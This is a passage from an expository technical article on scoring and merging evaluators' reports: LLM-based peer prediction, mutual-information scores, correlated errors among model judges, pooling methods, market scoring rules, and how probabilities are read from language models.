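The designer turns each reviewer's report into a prediction about what a peer will say. With two 90% accurate reviewers, the predicted probability that the peer will say "flawed" is 0.65 after a report of "flawed" and 0.12 after a report of "not flawed". A reviewer who found a flaw expects a score of −0.65 for reporting it and −1.42 for denying it. The honest report scores higher because it produces the prediction that matches the reviewer's own belief.

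The designer must already know these probabilities. One alternative is to learn them from reports on many similar tasks. Another, used in Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004), is to ask evaluators how they expect others to answer. Both are difficult with free text, because two reviews almost never contain the same words and nobody can state a probability for every paragraph a peer might write.

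Lu and colleagues, in their 2024 work on eliciting text evaluations, use a language model to make the prediction. Their Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism, or GPPM, gives an evaluator

log P(peer's review | evaluator's review),

with the model supplying the probability. The evaluator's review goes into the prompt, and the model then assigns a probability to each successive word or word fragment of the peer's review. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the score. A review that points out a circular induction step makes similar criticism by the peer less surprising, and so earns a higher score.

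This version needs a model whose word probabilities are available. For other models, Lu and colleagues break the peer's review into separate judgements and have a model rate, from −3 to 3, how strongly the evaluator's review contradicts or supports each one. The evaluator's score is the sum of these ratings. In both versions, a model first rewrites the reviews in a standard style so that reviewers don't earn points for similar vocabulary.

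A second mechanism, GSPPM, also puts a synopsis of the reviewed work, such as a paper's abstract, into the prompt. Restating the abstract then does little to improve the prediction. This removes one shared cue, the paper's subject, just as scoring neat and messy proofs separately removes neatness.

Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the model's predictions are close enough to the true probabilities. How much an evaluator could still gain by deviating depends on the model's error. The gain is larger if careful reading takes more effort, and smaller if it reveals more about the other review. Lu and colleagues call this assumption of accuracy strong, and it matters for subtle flaws. An ideal model would predict that most peers miss such a flaw, so mentioning it would not lower the score, but a real model may well predict that the peer will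 mention it too.

### What the tests on Yelp and conference reviews found

Lu and colleagues tested GPPM on Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants and on reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2020. They made the reviews worse in three ways and checked whether the average score fell. The table reports −log₁₀ of the p-value, so higher values mean stronger evidence. Values above 1.3 are significant at the usual 5% level.

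| Change to the review | ICLR, word probabilities | ICLR, judgements | Yelp, word probabilities | Yelp, judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a review of something else | 78.3 | 26.7 | 43.0 | 9.2 |
| Delete every other judgement | 59.9 | 18.9 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Delete every other sentence | 12.8 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The evidence is strong for the conference reviews and much weaker for the restaurant reviews. The last value in the table misses Lu and colleagues' own threshold for significance, although they report that the mechanism significantly penalised every change on both datasets. The other two small Yelp values only just pass the threshold, with 1,000 comparisons each. Perhaps one diner's review is less useful for predicting another's, since they may have eaten different dishes on different evenings.

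They also replaced human reviews of the ICLR papers with reviews by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average score fell in both cases, more so for GPT-3.5. As they had predicted, the evidence that human reviews scored higher than GPT-4's became much stronger when the prompt included the abstract.

An average difference doesn't make the score reliable for a single review, though. Lu and colleagues report that the differences are roughly normally distributed, with means and standard deviations that imply a human review outscores a GPT-4 review of the same paper about 56% of the time under GPPM and 64% under GSPPM. An editor could use such scores to compare two large groups of reviews, but not to decide whether a particular reviewer had done the work. The AI reviews came from 2023 models, and reviews from newer models may be harder to tell from human ones.

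### GEM: how much the review improves the prediction

Some reviews are easy to predict whatever the evaluator writes, perhaps because they are short or conventional. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, therefore subtract a baseline. Their *Generative Estimator for Mutual Information*, or GEM, is

log P(peer's review | evaluator's review) − log P(peer's review).

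The evaluator can't affect the second term, so subtracting it leaves the incentives unchanged but makes scores easier to compare across texts. If the model's probabilities are correct, the average score is exactly the Shannon mutual information. In the yes-or-no example, two honest reviewers average −0.44 under Miller and colleagues' rule, while a prediction that ignores the evaluator's report averages −0.57. The difference is the 0.13 calculated earlier.

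The peer's review doesn't have to be good. Suppose one evaluator's reviews are a noisier version of another's, meaning that randomly garbling the better reviews could produce them. Xu and colleagues prove that the better evaluator then scores at least as high, up to the model's error, if the peer's review is independent of both evaluators' reviews given the text. The theorem doesn't determine who should score higher when neither evaluator's reviews are a garbled version of the other's, which is true of many pairs. For example, one evaluator may understand induction better while the other writes more clearly.

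Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove every bad equilibrium. If all reviewers paste in the same paragraph, a model that has read one copy will assign the next a high probability. The model's baseline is based on language in general, so it may not reflect how common that paragraph is in this class. Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction avoids the problem because it uses the class's own reports to calculate agreement across texts.

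### Asking whether two reviews are about the same text

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, return to that comparison across texts, applying it to free-text reviews. They show a language model pairs of reviews, some responding to the same source and some to different sources, and ask whether both reviews in each pair respond to the same source. The score, *TVD-MI*, is the share of same-source pairs that the model calls "same" minus the share of different-source pairs that it calls "same". If the shares are 80% and 15%, the score is 0.65.

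The corrected agreement score is a special case. With only a yes or no from each reviewer, the model does best by answering "same" whenever the two reports agree. It would give that answer for 82% of real pairs and 61.5% of mixed ones, a difference of 0.205 again. A model that answers less well gives a smaller difference. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) states that, in general, the difference cannot exceed the true total-variation information, and equals it if the model judges every pair optimally.

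Robertson and Koyejo chose total variation because Shannon information has no upper limit for long texts, and large values are hard to establish from a sample. They consider methods that make no assumptions about the distribution and use only how often particular pairs of reports recur. With 100 pairs, and allowing a 5% chance of failure beyond the chosen error rate, such a method can't reliably certify more than 12.9 nats of Shannon information. With 10,000 pairs, the limit rises only to 22.1 nats. Total variation never exceeds 1, and the limit on what can be certified is already almost 1 with 100 pairs. The problem doesn't arise for a single yes-or-no criterion, where Shannon information is at most 0.69 nats.

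Robertson and Koyejo measured how often a pair of faithful responses scored higher than a pair with one problematic response. Chance would give 0.5. After manipulations designed to mislead the scoring, the rate was 0.70 to 0.77 for TVD-MI and 0.54 to 0.67 for models that judged quality directly. Robertson, Cha and colleagues (2024) report in *Implementability of Information Elicitation Mechanisms with Pre-Trained Language Models* that an earlier estimator from the same group also gave unmodified ICLR reviews higher average scores than manipulated ones.

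The weakness of asking "same source?" is that two reviews can both make clear that they are about the sum of the first n odd numbers without saying whether the proof works. Evaluators who paste the same generic paragraph into every review score nothing, because the model can't distinguish real pairs from mixed ones, but evaluators who summarise each proof could score nearly full marks. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their guarantee can fail when evaluators add shared but unhelpful content, and they treat the score as a measure of preserved information rather than of quality in general.

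### How the text scores compare

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* compares these methods on seven datasets: three of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. In 37 tests, a text becomes less informative, for example through deleted sentences or a reversed verdict, and a score passes if it falls significantly. In another 30 tests, a text changes in ways that add no information, such as rephrasing, filler or a shift in tone, and a score passes if it does not rise significantly.

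The comparison also introduces a new score that applies TVD-MI to single statements. A model splits the reference text into claims and checks whether the evaluator's text supports each one. It does the same with a reference for an unrelated text and subtracts the second result from the first. A generic remark tends to support claims in both references, so it adds little to the score. For the induction proof, one claim would be "the step assumes what it should prove", which a mere summary of the proof would not support.

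The last two columns give rank correlations with human ratings on the two sets of student peer reviews that have them.

| Score | Failed when information was removed (of 37) | Failed when text was manipulated (of 30) | Correlation, instructor as reference | Correlation, peer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 5 | 7 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| TVD-MI, whole review | 15 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| TVD-MI, single statements | 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
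| Four model judges | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.63 |

Model judges are vulnerable to manipulation partly because of the question they are asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge but none when it answered the narrower questions used in the two TVD-MI scores.

A score that hardly responds to anything would pass every manipulation test, so a perfect record on those tests doesn't by itself show that a score is hard to manipulate. Insensitivity may partly explain the perfect record of the whole-review version of TVD-MI, which also missed 15 of the 37 losses of information. The statement version missed only three, so insensitivity can't explain its record. However, all the manipulations were fixed in advance, and someone who could try many versions of a review and keep the highest-scoring one might still find a weakness.

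GEM did worse than in Xu and colleagues' original tests, where neither filler nor rephrasing raised its scores significantly. Five of its seven failures came from reviews for ICLR 2026. One of them involved a stronger form of rephrasing that also let the model reorganise the review, but this raised GEM's scores by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 and 0.17 for the two most robust judges.

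All four judges failed some tests in which a model wrote a new text from superficial context, such as a paper's abstract or the opening of a news story. On one set of medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated these texts 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals. The judge may have been right to prefer them, because the superficial context in a question-answering task is the question itself, and a model that knows some medicine could have written better answers.

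Most of this evidence is indirect for scoring evaluators against one another, because only two of the seven datasets use a peer's text as the reference. The other five use a trusted text. Only one of the two peer-reference datasets, with 165 student reviews, also has human ratings. On that dataset, the statement version and GEM come fairly close to the judges, while whole-review TVD-MI is almost unrelated to the ratings. The statement version reaches only 0.20 on the student reviews from Wu and Hartline's courses, where the instructor's review is the reference.

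The results tables also leave out scoring rules that work on yes-or-no criteria, including ElicitationGPT and the Aligned Scoring Rule. An instructor who has a reference review therefore can't tell from these results whether a list of criteria or a comparison of statements would work better.

### Paying for agreement with the majority

Corrected agreement requires reports on several similar texts. With only one text, a designer could go back to majority agreement and adjust the size of the rewards and penalties. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (Chen and Golab, 2026) analyses such a scheme. Evaluators in the majority share a fixed reward, those in the minority share a fixed penalty, and the designer chooses the ratio of the reward to the penalty.

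Chen and Golab compare evaluators who report what they found with evaluators who always give the answer that seemed more likely beforehand. They calculate which ratios make honest reporting both the better choice and worth the effort. A larger reward doesn't always help. If evaluators who ignore the text are in the majority more often, it benefits them more, so honest reporting is the better choice only when the ratio is below some limit. Ratios below that limit may be too low to make honest work worth the effort, in which case no ratio satisfies both conditions. In one of their examples, five of eleven evaluators ignore the text and the other six are right only 55% of the time.

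The analysis assumes that fewer than half of the evaluators ignore the text, and Chen and Golab say that it doesn't rule out everyone doing so. This is a serious problem here. Suppose five reviewers judge one base case. If all five say "not flawed" without reading, they split the whole reward and nobody is penalized. If all five read it and are 90% accurate, they split the same reward, but 41% of the time at least one of them is in the minority and is penalized. For any ratio, the group that reads earns less in total on average, even before counting the effort of reading.

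### Rankings

Simple agreement works much better when evaluators compare texts. Chen and colleagues ask each evaluator to rank several items. For each pair of items, an evaluator gains a point if a peer ranks the two in the same order and loses a point if the peer reverses them. If one reviewer ranks three proofs A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 1.

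Scoring reviewers on how they order two proofs needs no correction, because before anyone reads the proofs, A is as likely to be better than B as the reverse. Even weak evidence that A is better makes it more likely than not that a peer will put A first. If each reviewer orders a pair correctly 75% of the time, with independent mistakes, a reviewer expects a peer to agree with probability 0.625. By contrast, a sound base case is four times as common as a flawed one, so a reviewer with weak evidence of a flaw expects peers to disagree.

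Chen and colleagues prove that, if the peers are honest, an honest ranking gives an evaluator at least as good a chance of reaching any score as a dishonest one. This is a stronger guarantee than the highest average score, and it matters in a course, where a student may care only about reaching the score needed for an A. The proof starts from a dishonest ranking and repeatedly swaps two neighbouring items that are in the wrong order according to the evaluator's own evidence. Each swap makes high scores at least as likely, and the process ends at the honest ranking.

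There are still dishonest equilibria. For example, evaluators agree perfectly if they all rank the proofs by student number. Chen and colleagues address this by giving each evaluator the items under random labels, so that there is no shared order to follow. In their model, evaluators then score higher if they all rank honestly than if they all follow any other strategy, except that they score the same if they all reverse their honest rankings.

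Randomly labeling the proofs prevents reviewers from coordinating on labels, but they can still coordinate on features of the text, such as length or handwriting. Reviewers who all rank proofs by length, for example, will agree however the proofs are labeled. The theorem excludes this case because evaluators in its model observe only noisy evidence of each item's quality.

Rankings also suit some criteria better than others. The theorem assumes that no two items are equally good. If one proof in five has a flawed base case, 68% of pairs of proofs have the same answer on that criterion, so there is usually nothing to rank. Rankings suit clarity better because it varies by degree, and reviewers who disagree about whether a proof is "unclear" may still agree on which of two proofs is easier to follow.

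## Merging the reports of several evaluators into one judgement

When three reviewers read the same proof, the instructor can score each separately but still needs one answer about the base case.

If the reports are probabilities, the instructor can average them, which statisticians call *linear pooling*. The main alternative, *logarithmic pooling*, converts each probability r to its log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), averages those and converts the result back to a probability. Either method can give some reviewers more weight than others, as long as the weights add up to 1.

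The linear and logarithmic pools differ most when one reviewer is nearly certain. If one reviewer puts the probability of a flaw at 0.7 and another puts it at 0.01, the linear pool is 0.355 and the logarithmic pool is 0.13. If the second reviewer reports 0.001 instead, the linear pool hardly changes, but the logarithmic pool drops to 0.05. A single report of 0 makes the logarithmic pool 0, whatever the others report. Written reviews therefore cause the same problem here as under the logarithmic scoring rule.

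### A matching pool for each scoring rule

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, show that each strictly proper scoring rule has a natural pooling method. In the ruler picture, each report is a ruler that touches the curve G. Average the reviewers' rulers, then slide the averaged ruler up until it touches the curve. The point where it touches is the pooled probability p*, which satisfies

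G′(p*) = w₁·G′(r₁) + … + wₙ·G′(rₙ),

where the w's are the weights.

On a yes-or-no question, G′(r) is the score for reporting r if the answer is yes minus the score if it is no. Under the quadratic rule this difference is 2r − 1, so averaging the differences is the same as averaging the probabilities, and the matching method is linear pooling. Under the logarithmic rule the difference is the log-odds of r, so the matching method is logarithmic pooling.

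Suppose a teaching assistant receives a quadratic score for one report on the base case and pays each of two reviewers half of their own quadratic score. If the reviewers say 0.7 and 0.01 and the assistant reports the average, 0.355, the assistant keeps 0.119 whether or not the base case is flawed. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that any other report would earn the assistant less in at least one of the two cases.

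Reviewers can exploit the same arithmetic. If the two agree beforehand to report 0.355, their combined score rises by 0.24 whether or not the flaw is present. The instructor sees perfect agreement, although one reviewer suspected a flaw and the other had almost ruled it out. An instructor who scores reviewers separately should therefore collect their reports before they can confer.

The theorem doesn't cover the V-shaped rule, whose curve is straight on either side of the prior. When reviewers disagree about which side of the prior is right, a line with their average slope touches this curve only at the corner. A single dissenter among ten would return the merged probability to the prior of 0.2, so an instructor who scores with the V-shaped rule should use a different method for merging.

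### Three reviewers who all say 0.7

If all three reviewers put the probability of a flaw at 0.7, both pools give 0.7, because both are averages. This is the right answer if all three noticed the same suspicious line and nothing else.

Three reviewers who each report a 0.7 probability that a proof is flawed may have noticed different things. One may have found the arithmetic odd, another may have seen that the proof starts at n = 2, and the third may know that the author copied from an unreliable source. If the prior probability of a flaw is 0.2, a report of 0.7 means the reviewer's evidence raised the odds of a flaw from 1:4 to 7:3, a factor of about 9.3. Three independent pieces of evidence this strong raise the odds to about 203:1, a probability of 0.995.

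The three numbers are the same in both cases, so the instructor cannot use them alone to choose between 0.7 and 0.995. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, model the cases in between by assuming that any two evaluators share a fraction ρ of their evidence. The instructor measures each reviewer's evidence as the reported log-odds minus the prior log-odds. The instructor then adds up these differences for all n reviewers, multiplies the sum by 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) and adds the result to the prior log-odds. Three reports of 0.7 then give these results:

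| Fraction of evidence shared | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged probability of a flaw | 0.995 | 0.968 | 0.877 | 0.7 |

The formula assumes normally distributed evidence and a common prior, and the instructor has to know ρ.

If the instructor eventually finds out the answers, they can adjust the reviewers' weights after each proof, based on past performance. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that, with the matching pool and a bounded rule, gradual adjustments do nearly as well in the long run as the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. But the weights add up to 1, so the merged probability always lies between the lowest report and the highest, and no choice of weights can turn three reports of 0.7 into 0.995.

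### Counting yes, no and silence

If reviewers may only answer "flawed", "not flawed" or nothing, the obvious way to merge their answers is a majority vote. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. However, a majority vote ignores how common flaws are and treats missed flaws and false alarms alike.

An instructor who knows the reviewers' error rates can do better. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of flawed base cases and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. They say "flawed" for 70% of flawed base cases and 10% of sound ones, so each such report multiplies the odds of a flaw by seven. They say "not flawed" for 30% of flawed base cases and 90% of sound ones, so each such report divides the odds by three. The prior odds of a flaw are 1:4.

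| Three reports | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|
| Flawed, flawed, not flawed | 0.80 |
| Flawed, abstain, abstain | 0.64 |
| Flawed, not flawed, not flawed | 0.16 |

Here an abstention leaves the odds unchanged, which is right if abstaining is unrelated to whether the base case is flawed. An instructor who counted the two abstentions in the second row as "not flawed" would get 0.16 instead of 0.64.

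Entering an abstention as the prior probability, 0.2, is a milder version of the same mistake. The linear pool of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 is 0.37, so two evaluators who never looked at the base case would pull the third's report most of the way back to the prior. Treating an abstention as the prior makes sense when scoring it, but not when averaging it with other reports.

A reviewer's silence on a point is sometimes evidence. If reviewers don't mention the base case in 60% of sound proofs but only 30% of flawed ones, each review that doesn't mention it halves the odds that the proof is flawed.

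### Estimating error rates without the answers

The instructor rarely knows the error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate them for medical records, where observers may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true answer.

The method starts with a rough probability that each proof's base case is flawed, such as the share of reviewers who flagged it. It treats these probabilities as correct and estimates how often each reviewer gives each response to flawed and to sound base cases. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability for each proof, as in the table above, and repeats both steps until the probabilities stop changing much. Toloka's *crowdkit* documentation describes these two steps and the table of error rates they use. An abstention can be treated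 as a third response with its own rates, so the method can account for a reviewer who abstains more often on flawed base cases than on sound ones, or the reverse.

Like the estimates from the three teaching assistants' agreement, this calculation assumes independent mistakes, and its results can be badly wrong when mistakes are not independent. For example, three of five reviewers might paste in answers from the same AI model, which is right 80% of the time, while the other two read carefully and independently and are right 90% of the time. The three copied answers always match, and if mistakes were independent, the best explanation would be that those answers are always correct. The method therefore estimates that the copiers are never wrong and that each careful reader is wrong on 26% of the proofs.

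### Nine judges worth two votes

AI models can make the same mistakes even when they don't copy each other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

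The panel of nine models reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, and the best single model reached 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. Weighting the models by their accuracy raised the panel's result only to 72.2%, and Dawid and Skene's method lowered it to 70.7%.

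Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors into an effective number of votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the correlation. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes. Some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. But the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. Srinivasan and colleagues' discount for shared evidence has the same form as Kohli's formula, so three reviewers who share half their evidence count as 1.5.

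Strong models from different companies still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better on 400 test questions. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent votes. An eleven-model panel that mixed strong and weak models counted as 3.8, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three strong models. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of votes, which measures how much independent information a panel contains, doesn't predict the majority's accuracy.

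They recommend choosing the voting method on a small set of trusted examples. On eight sets of human-labelled factual claims, this procedure selected a plain majority vote every time. For an instructor, a few dozen proofs with known answers are probably more useful than a clever formula, because they can at least show whether the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws.

### Majorities that contradict each other

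Merging can also go wrong across criteria. Suppose a short written argument passes only if it cites evidence and its reasoning is valid, and three reviewers judge it as follows.

| Reviewer | Evidence cited? | Reasoning valid? | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's judgements are consistent, but the majority's judgements are not, a problem known as the *discursive dilemma*. The text passes if the instructor merges the reviewers' answers on each criterion and then works out the verdict, but it fails if the instructor merges their verdicts.

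Neither method is always more accurate. The next table gives the probability that the merged verdict is correct if each reviewer is right 80% of the time on each criterion and mistakes are independent.

| The text | Merging by criterion | Merging by verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both criteria | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Meets one criterion | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Meets neither | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Verdict voting rejects too many good texts because each reviewer has two chances to find a fault that isn't there. However, it is slightly better at rejecting bad texts than voting on each criterion separately. If every failing text meets exactly one criterion, verdict voting is right more often when fewer than 20% of texts deserve to pass.

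Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the two methods in general and find that merging by criterion is usually, but not always, better at reaching the right verdict. It is always better if the group must also be right for the right reasons. That matters for feedback, because two reviewers can correctly reject a text while blaming different faults, one of which doesn't exist. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) extend the analysis and also favour merging by criterion, although they note that it isn't always easy to implement. De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, find that voting on the criteria is more efficient for a group of any finite size if its members are rational and all want the right outcome. Such members could presumably adapt their votes to how rare good texts are, which the reviewers in the table don't do.

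Both methods ignore the size of each majority. If a criterion has a 50% chance of being met before the vote, a two-to-one vote by these reviewers that it is met raises the chance to 80%. Two independent criteria with such votes are both met with probability 0.64, so passing the text is reasonable. Four are all met with probability only 0.41. An instructor who checks an induction proof by majority on four criteria could therefore find all of them met and still pass a proof that is more likely than not to have a fault. Multiplying the merged probabilities avoids this if the criteria are independent. Rabinowicz and Bovens consider a version of merging by criterion that takes the size of the majorities into account. Alabert, Farré and Montes (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules for the Discursive Dilemma*, look for the best rule for two criteria when the reviewers' accuracy is known.

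### Reporting one after another

The instructor can let each reviewer update a shared probability instead of merging the reports afterwards. In Robin Hanson's *market scoring rule* (2003), this probability starts at the prior. Each reviewer in turn may change it and receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. Reviewers can't change the old score, so with a proper rule, a reviewer who has only one turn does best by entering their true belief.

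With the logarithmic rule and three reviewers, the payments might look like this.

| Reviewer | Change in probability | Payment if flawed | Payment if sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.92 | −0.47 |
| Second | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.34 | −0.51 |
| Third | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| Total | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1.50 | −2.08 |

The total payment depends only on the starting and final probabilities, so the instructor pays at most 1.61 however many people take part. A reviewer who leaves the probability unchanged earns nothing.

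The final probability is the last reviewer's belief. As Neyman and Roughgarden point out, it combines the others' information only if the last reviewer has learned from their reports. If three reviewers each enter 0.7 without considering the earlier reports, the probability ends at 0.7. If they do consider them, and know that their evidence is independent, the probability moves from 0.7 to 0.956 to 0.995. The second reviewer therefore has to work out how much of the first reviewer's evidence is new, which was originally the instructor's problem.

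Researchers have used these markets to judge published work. *Predicting replicability* analyses four projects in which scientists traded contracts that paid out if a repeat experiment confirmed a published finding. A logarithmic market scoring rule set the prices.

### Paying reviewers to explain themselves

If the first reviewer writes "the proof never checks n = 1", the second can tell whether both are suspicious for the same reason. Srinivasan and colleagues use their model to calculate how much such explanations help. Suppose ten reviewers all rely on the same clue for half of their evidence and each has a private clue for the other half. Together they hold as much evidence as 5.5 independent reviewers. The instructor can recover only about 1.8 reviewers' worth from their probabilities alone, because a high probability could come from either clue. If the reviewers instead share many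 different clues in different combinations, explanations help much less, raising the figure from 1.8 to about 2.0.

Writing out reasons takes effort, and under a market scoring rule a reviewer earns as much for a number alone as for a number with reasons. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore add a supervisor, who reads each report and announces an updated probability. Each reviewer earns a multiple of the improvement in the supervisor's logarithmic score, and the supervisor earns a logarithmic score at every step. Before anyone reports, the supervisor commits to ignoring any report without reasons.

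A reviewer who raises the supervisor's probability from 0.2 to the reviewer's own honest 0.7 expects to improve the supervisor's logarithmic score by 0.58. The reviewer is paid a multiple of that improvement, but earns nothing without giving reasons. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if the multiple is large enough to cover the effort of writing, there is an equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly and gives reasons. The supervisor's commitment to ignore numbers without reasons has to be binding, because the supervisor would score better by using a convincing one.

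The payment covers a reviewer's effort only on average across the things they might find. A reviewer who has read the proof and agrees with the supervisor's current probability expects to earn nothing from a report, so they have no reason to write one. An instructor who also wants reports that confirm the current probability would need to pay for them separately or make reviewers commit to writing a report before they read the proof.

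The incentive to give true reasons is also weaker than the incentive to give true probabilities. A reviewer who suspects a flaw because the author is a weak student could comment on the algebra instead, and would earn the same reward if the comment moved the supervisor to the same probability. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also rewarding reviewers for the supervisor's later scores, because false reasons make it harder for later reviewers to recognise what is new. Their paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how well people would respond to these incentives.

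### When the merged report decides what anyone checks

Reviewers can lose their incentive to be honest if the instructor uses the merged report to decide which proofs to check and then scores the reviewers on those proofs, as many instructors would.

Suppose the instructor has time to check only one of two proofs and picks the one with the higher reported probability of a flaw. A reviewer whose report decides the choice thinks the first proof has a 0.5 probability of being flawed and is sure that the second is sound. If the reviewer reports honestly, the instructor checks the first proof, and the reviewer expects a quadratic score of 0.75. If the reviewer instead reports 0 for the first and 0.01 for the second, the instructor checks the second proof rather than the suspicious one, and the reviewer expects a score of 0.9999.

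*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that when the forecasts determine the choice with certainty, as in "always take the top option", no scoring rule makes truthful reporting always best. The remedy is to give every proof some chance of being checked and scale the scores as for random spot checks. If the instructor checks the top-ranked proof with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the honest reviewer expects a total score of 1.75 and the dishonest one 1.50.

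Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) used this remedy with real money in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. They then tried to replicate the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random from the remaining 17. Payoffs were scaled up by the inverse of each experiment's chance of selection, so traders had a reason to trade carefully on the middle group too. Ten of the top 12 experiments and four of the bottom 12 replicated. Holzmeister and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, but it shows that such a market can work in practice.

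Random selection means the instructor sometimes checks a proof that nobody suspects. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead proposes scoring people on something that can be observed for every option. For example, a teaching assistant could quickly check every base case, and the instructor could then always give the most suspicious proof a full check. But subtle flaws that the assistant tends to miss would again go unreported.

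None of this helps if reviewers care about the decision itself. Suppose the instructor returns any proof with a merged probability of at least 0.5, and one reviewer, whose true belief is 0.6, is a friend of the author. If that reviewer's report decides the outcome, lowering it to 0.49 worsens their expected score by only 0.012 under the quadratic rule, which they may accept to help a friend. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that keep such experts honest, but an instructor can usually avoid the problem more easily by assigning the proof to someone else.

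## Rewarding AI models as evaluators

During training, developers sample a language model's outputs, score them and adjust the model so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely. The model doesn't have to know that there is a score, unlike a student, who can work out which report has the highest expected score to get a good mark. For the model, properness describes which reports this training favours.

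Suppose a model responds in the same way to 100 proofs, and 20 of them have a flawed base case. Under the quadratic rule, the model gets the highest average score on these proofs by reporting a 0.2 probability of a flaw. Training therefore pushes the model towards reporting the frequency of flaws among proofs it can't tell apart, and this frequency takes the place of a belief. The score rises further if the model learns to tell the flawed proofs from the others.

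Strict properness matters more for models than for people. When the V-shaped rule gives the same reward for reporting 0.3 and 0.9, a human reviewer may still tell the truth out of habit, but the reward gives a model no incentive to choose one report over the other.

Strictly proper rules can also lead to different results, because training may stop well short of the best report. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with three such rules. The logarithmic rule learned fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets, and the quadratic rule was the slowest and worst. (The logarithmic rule, applied to each next word, is also the standard way to train language models.)

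### How to read a probability from a model

A developer can get a model's probability that a text has a flaw by prompting the model to state it, looking up the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the next word, or running the model many times and counting how often the answer is yes.

The frequency of a verdict across runs, its next-word probability and the model's stated confidence can differ widely. Suppose a model reasons about the base case before giving a verdict, and 12 of 20 runs end in "flawed". The frequency is 0.6. But by the end of each run the reasoning has determined the verdict, so the next-word probability of that verdict may be 0.99, and the model may state a confidence of 85%. Without reasoning, the frequency and the next-word probability agree, apart from sampling noise, because sampling draws words with those probabilities.

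Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured this problem on factual questions. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, a measure called *expected calibration error*. The error was 0.36 for next-word probabilities, and they attribute it to the model committing to an answer while it reasons.

The frequency of a verdict across repeated runs can overstate its probability. If a model is rewarded only for right answers and the flaw has a probability of 0.6, saying "flawed" every time earns 0.6 on average, while saying it 60% of the time earns 0.52. Training therefore pushes the frequency towards 1. A misconception can also produce the same wrong verdict in all 20 runs, which makes the model look certain.

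Stated probabilities are easy to check for consistency because the probability that a base case is flawed and the probability that it is sound should add up to 1. Damani and colleagues added up a model's confidence in competing answers and found that the totals were close to 1 on the kind of question used in training but exceeded 1 on other kinds.

A developer with access to the model's internal activations can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the verdict from them. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with written verdicts and next-word probabilities, one criterion at a time. The table gives results for two sizes of the same model family, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. The general tasks are scored by weighted accuracy and the science questions by macro-F1, which gives equal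 importance to met and unmet criteria.

| Method | General tasks, 1.7B | General tasks, 8B | Science, 1.7B | Science, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | 0.518 | 0.888 | 0.443 | 0.609 |
| Next-word probability | 0.766 | 0.907 | 0.449 | 0.756 |
| Probe | 0.875 | 0.914 | 0.835 | 0.864 |

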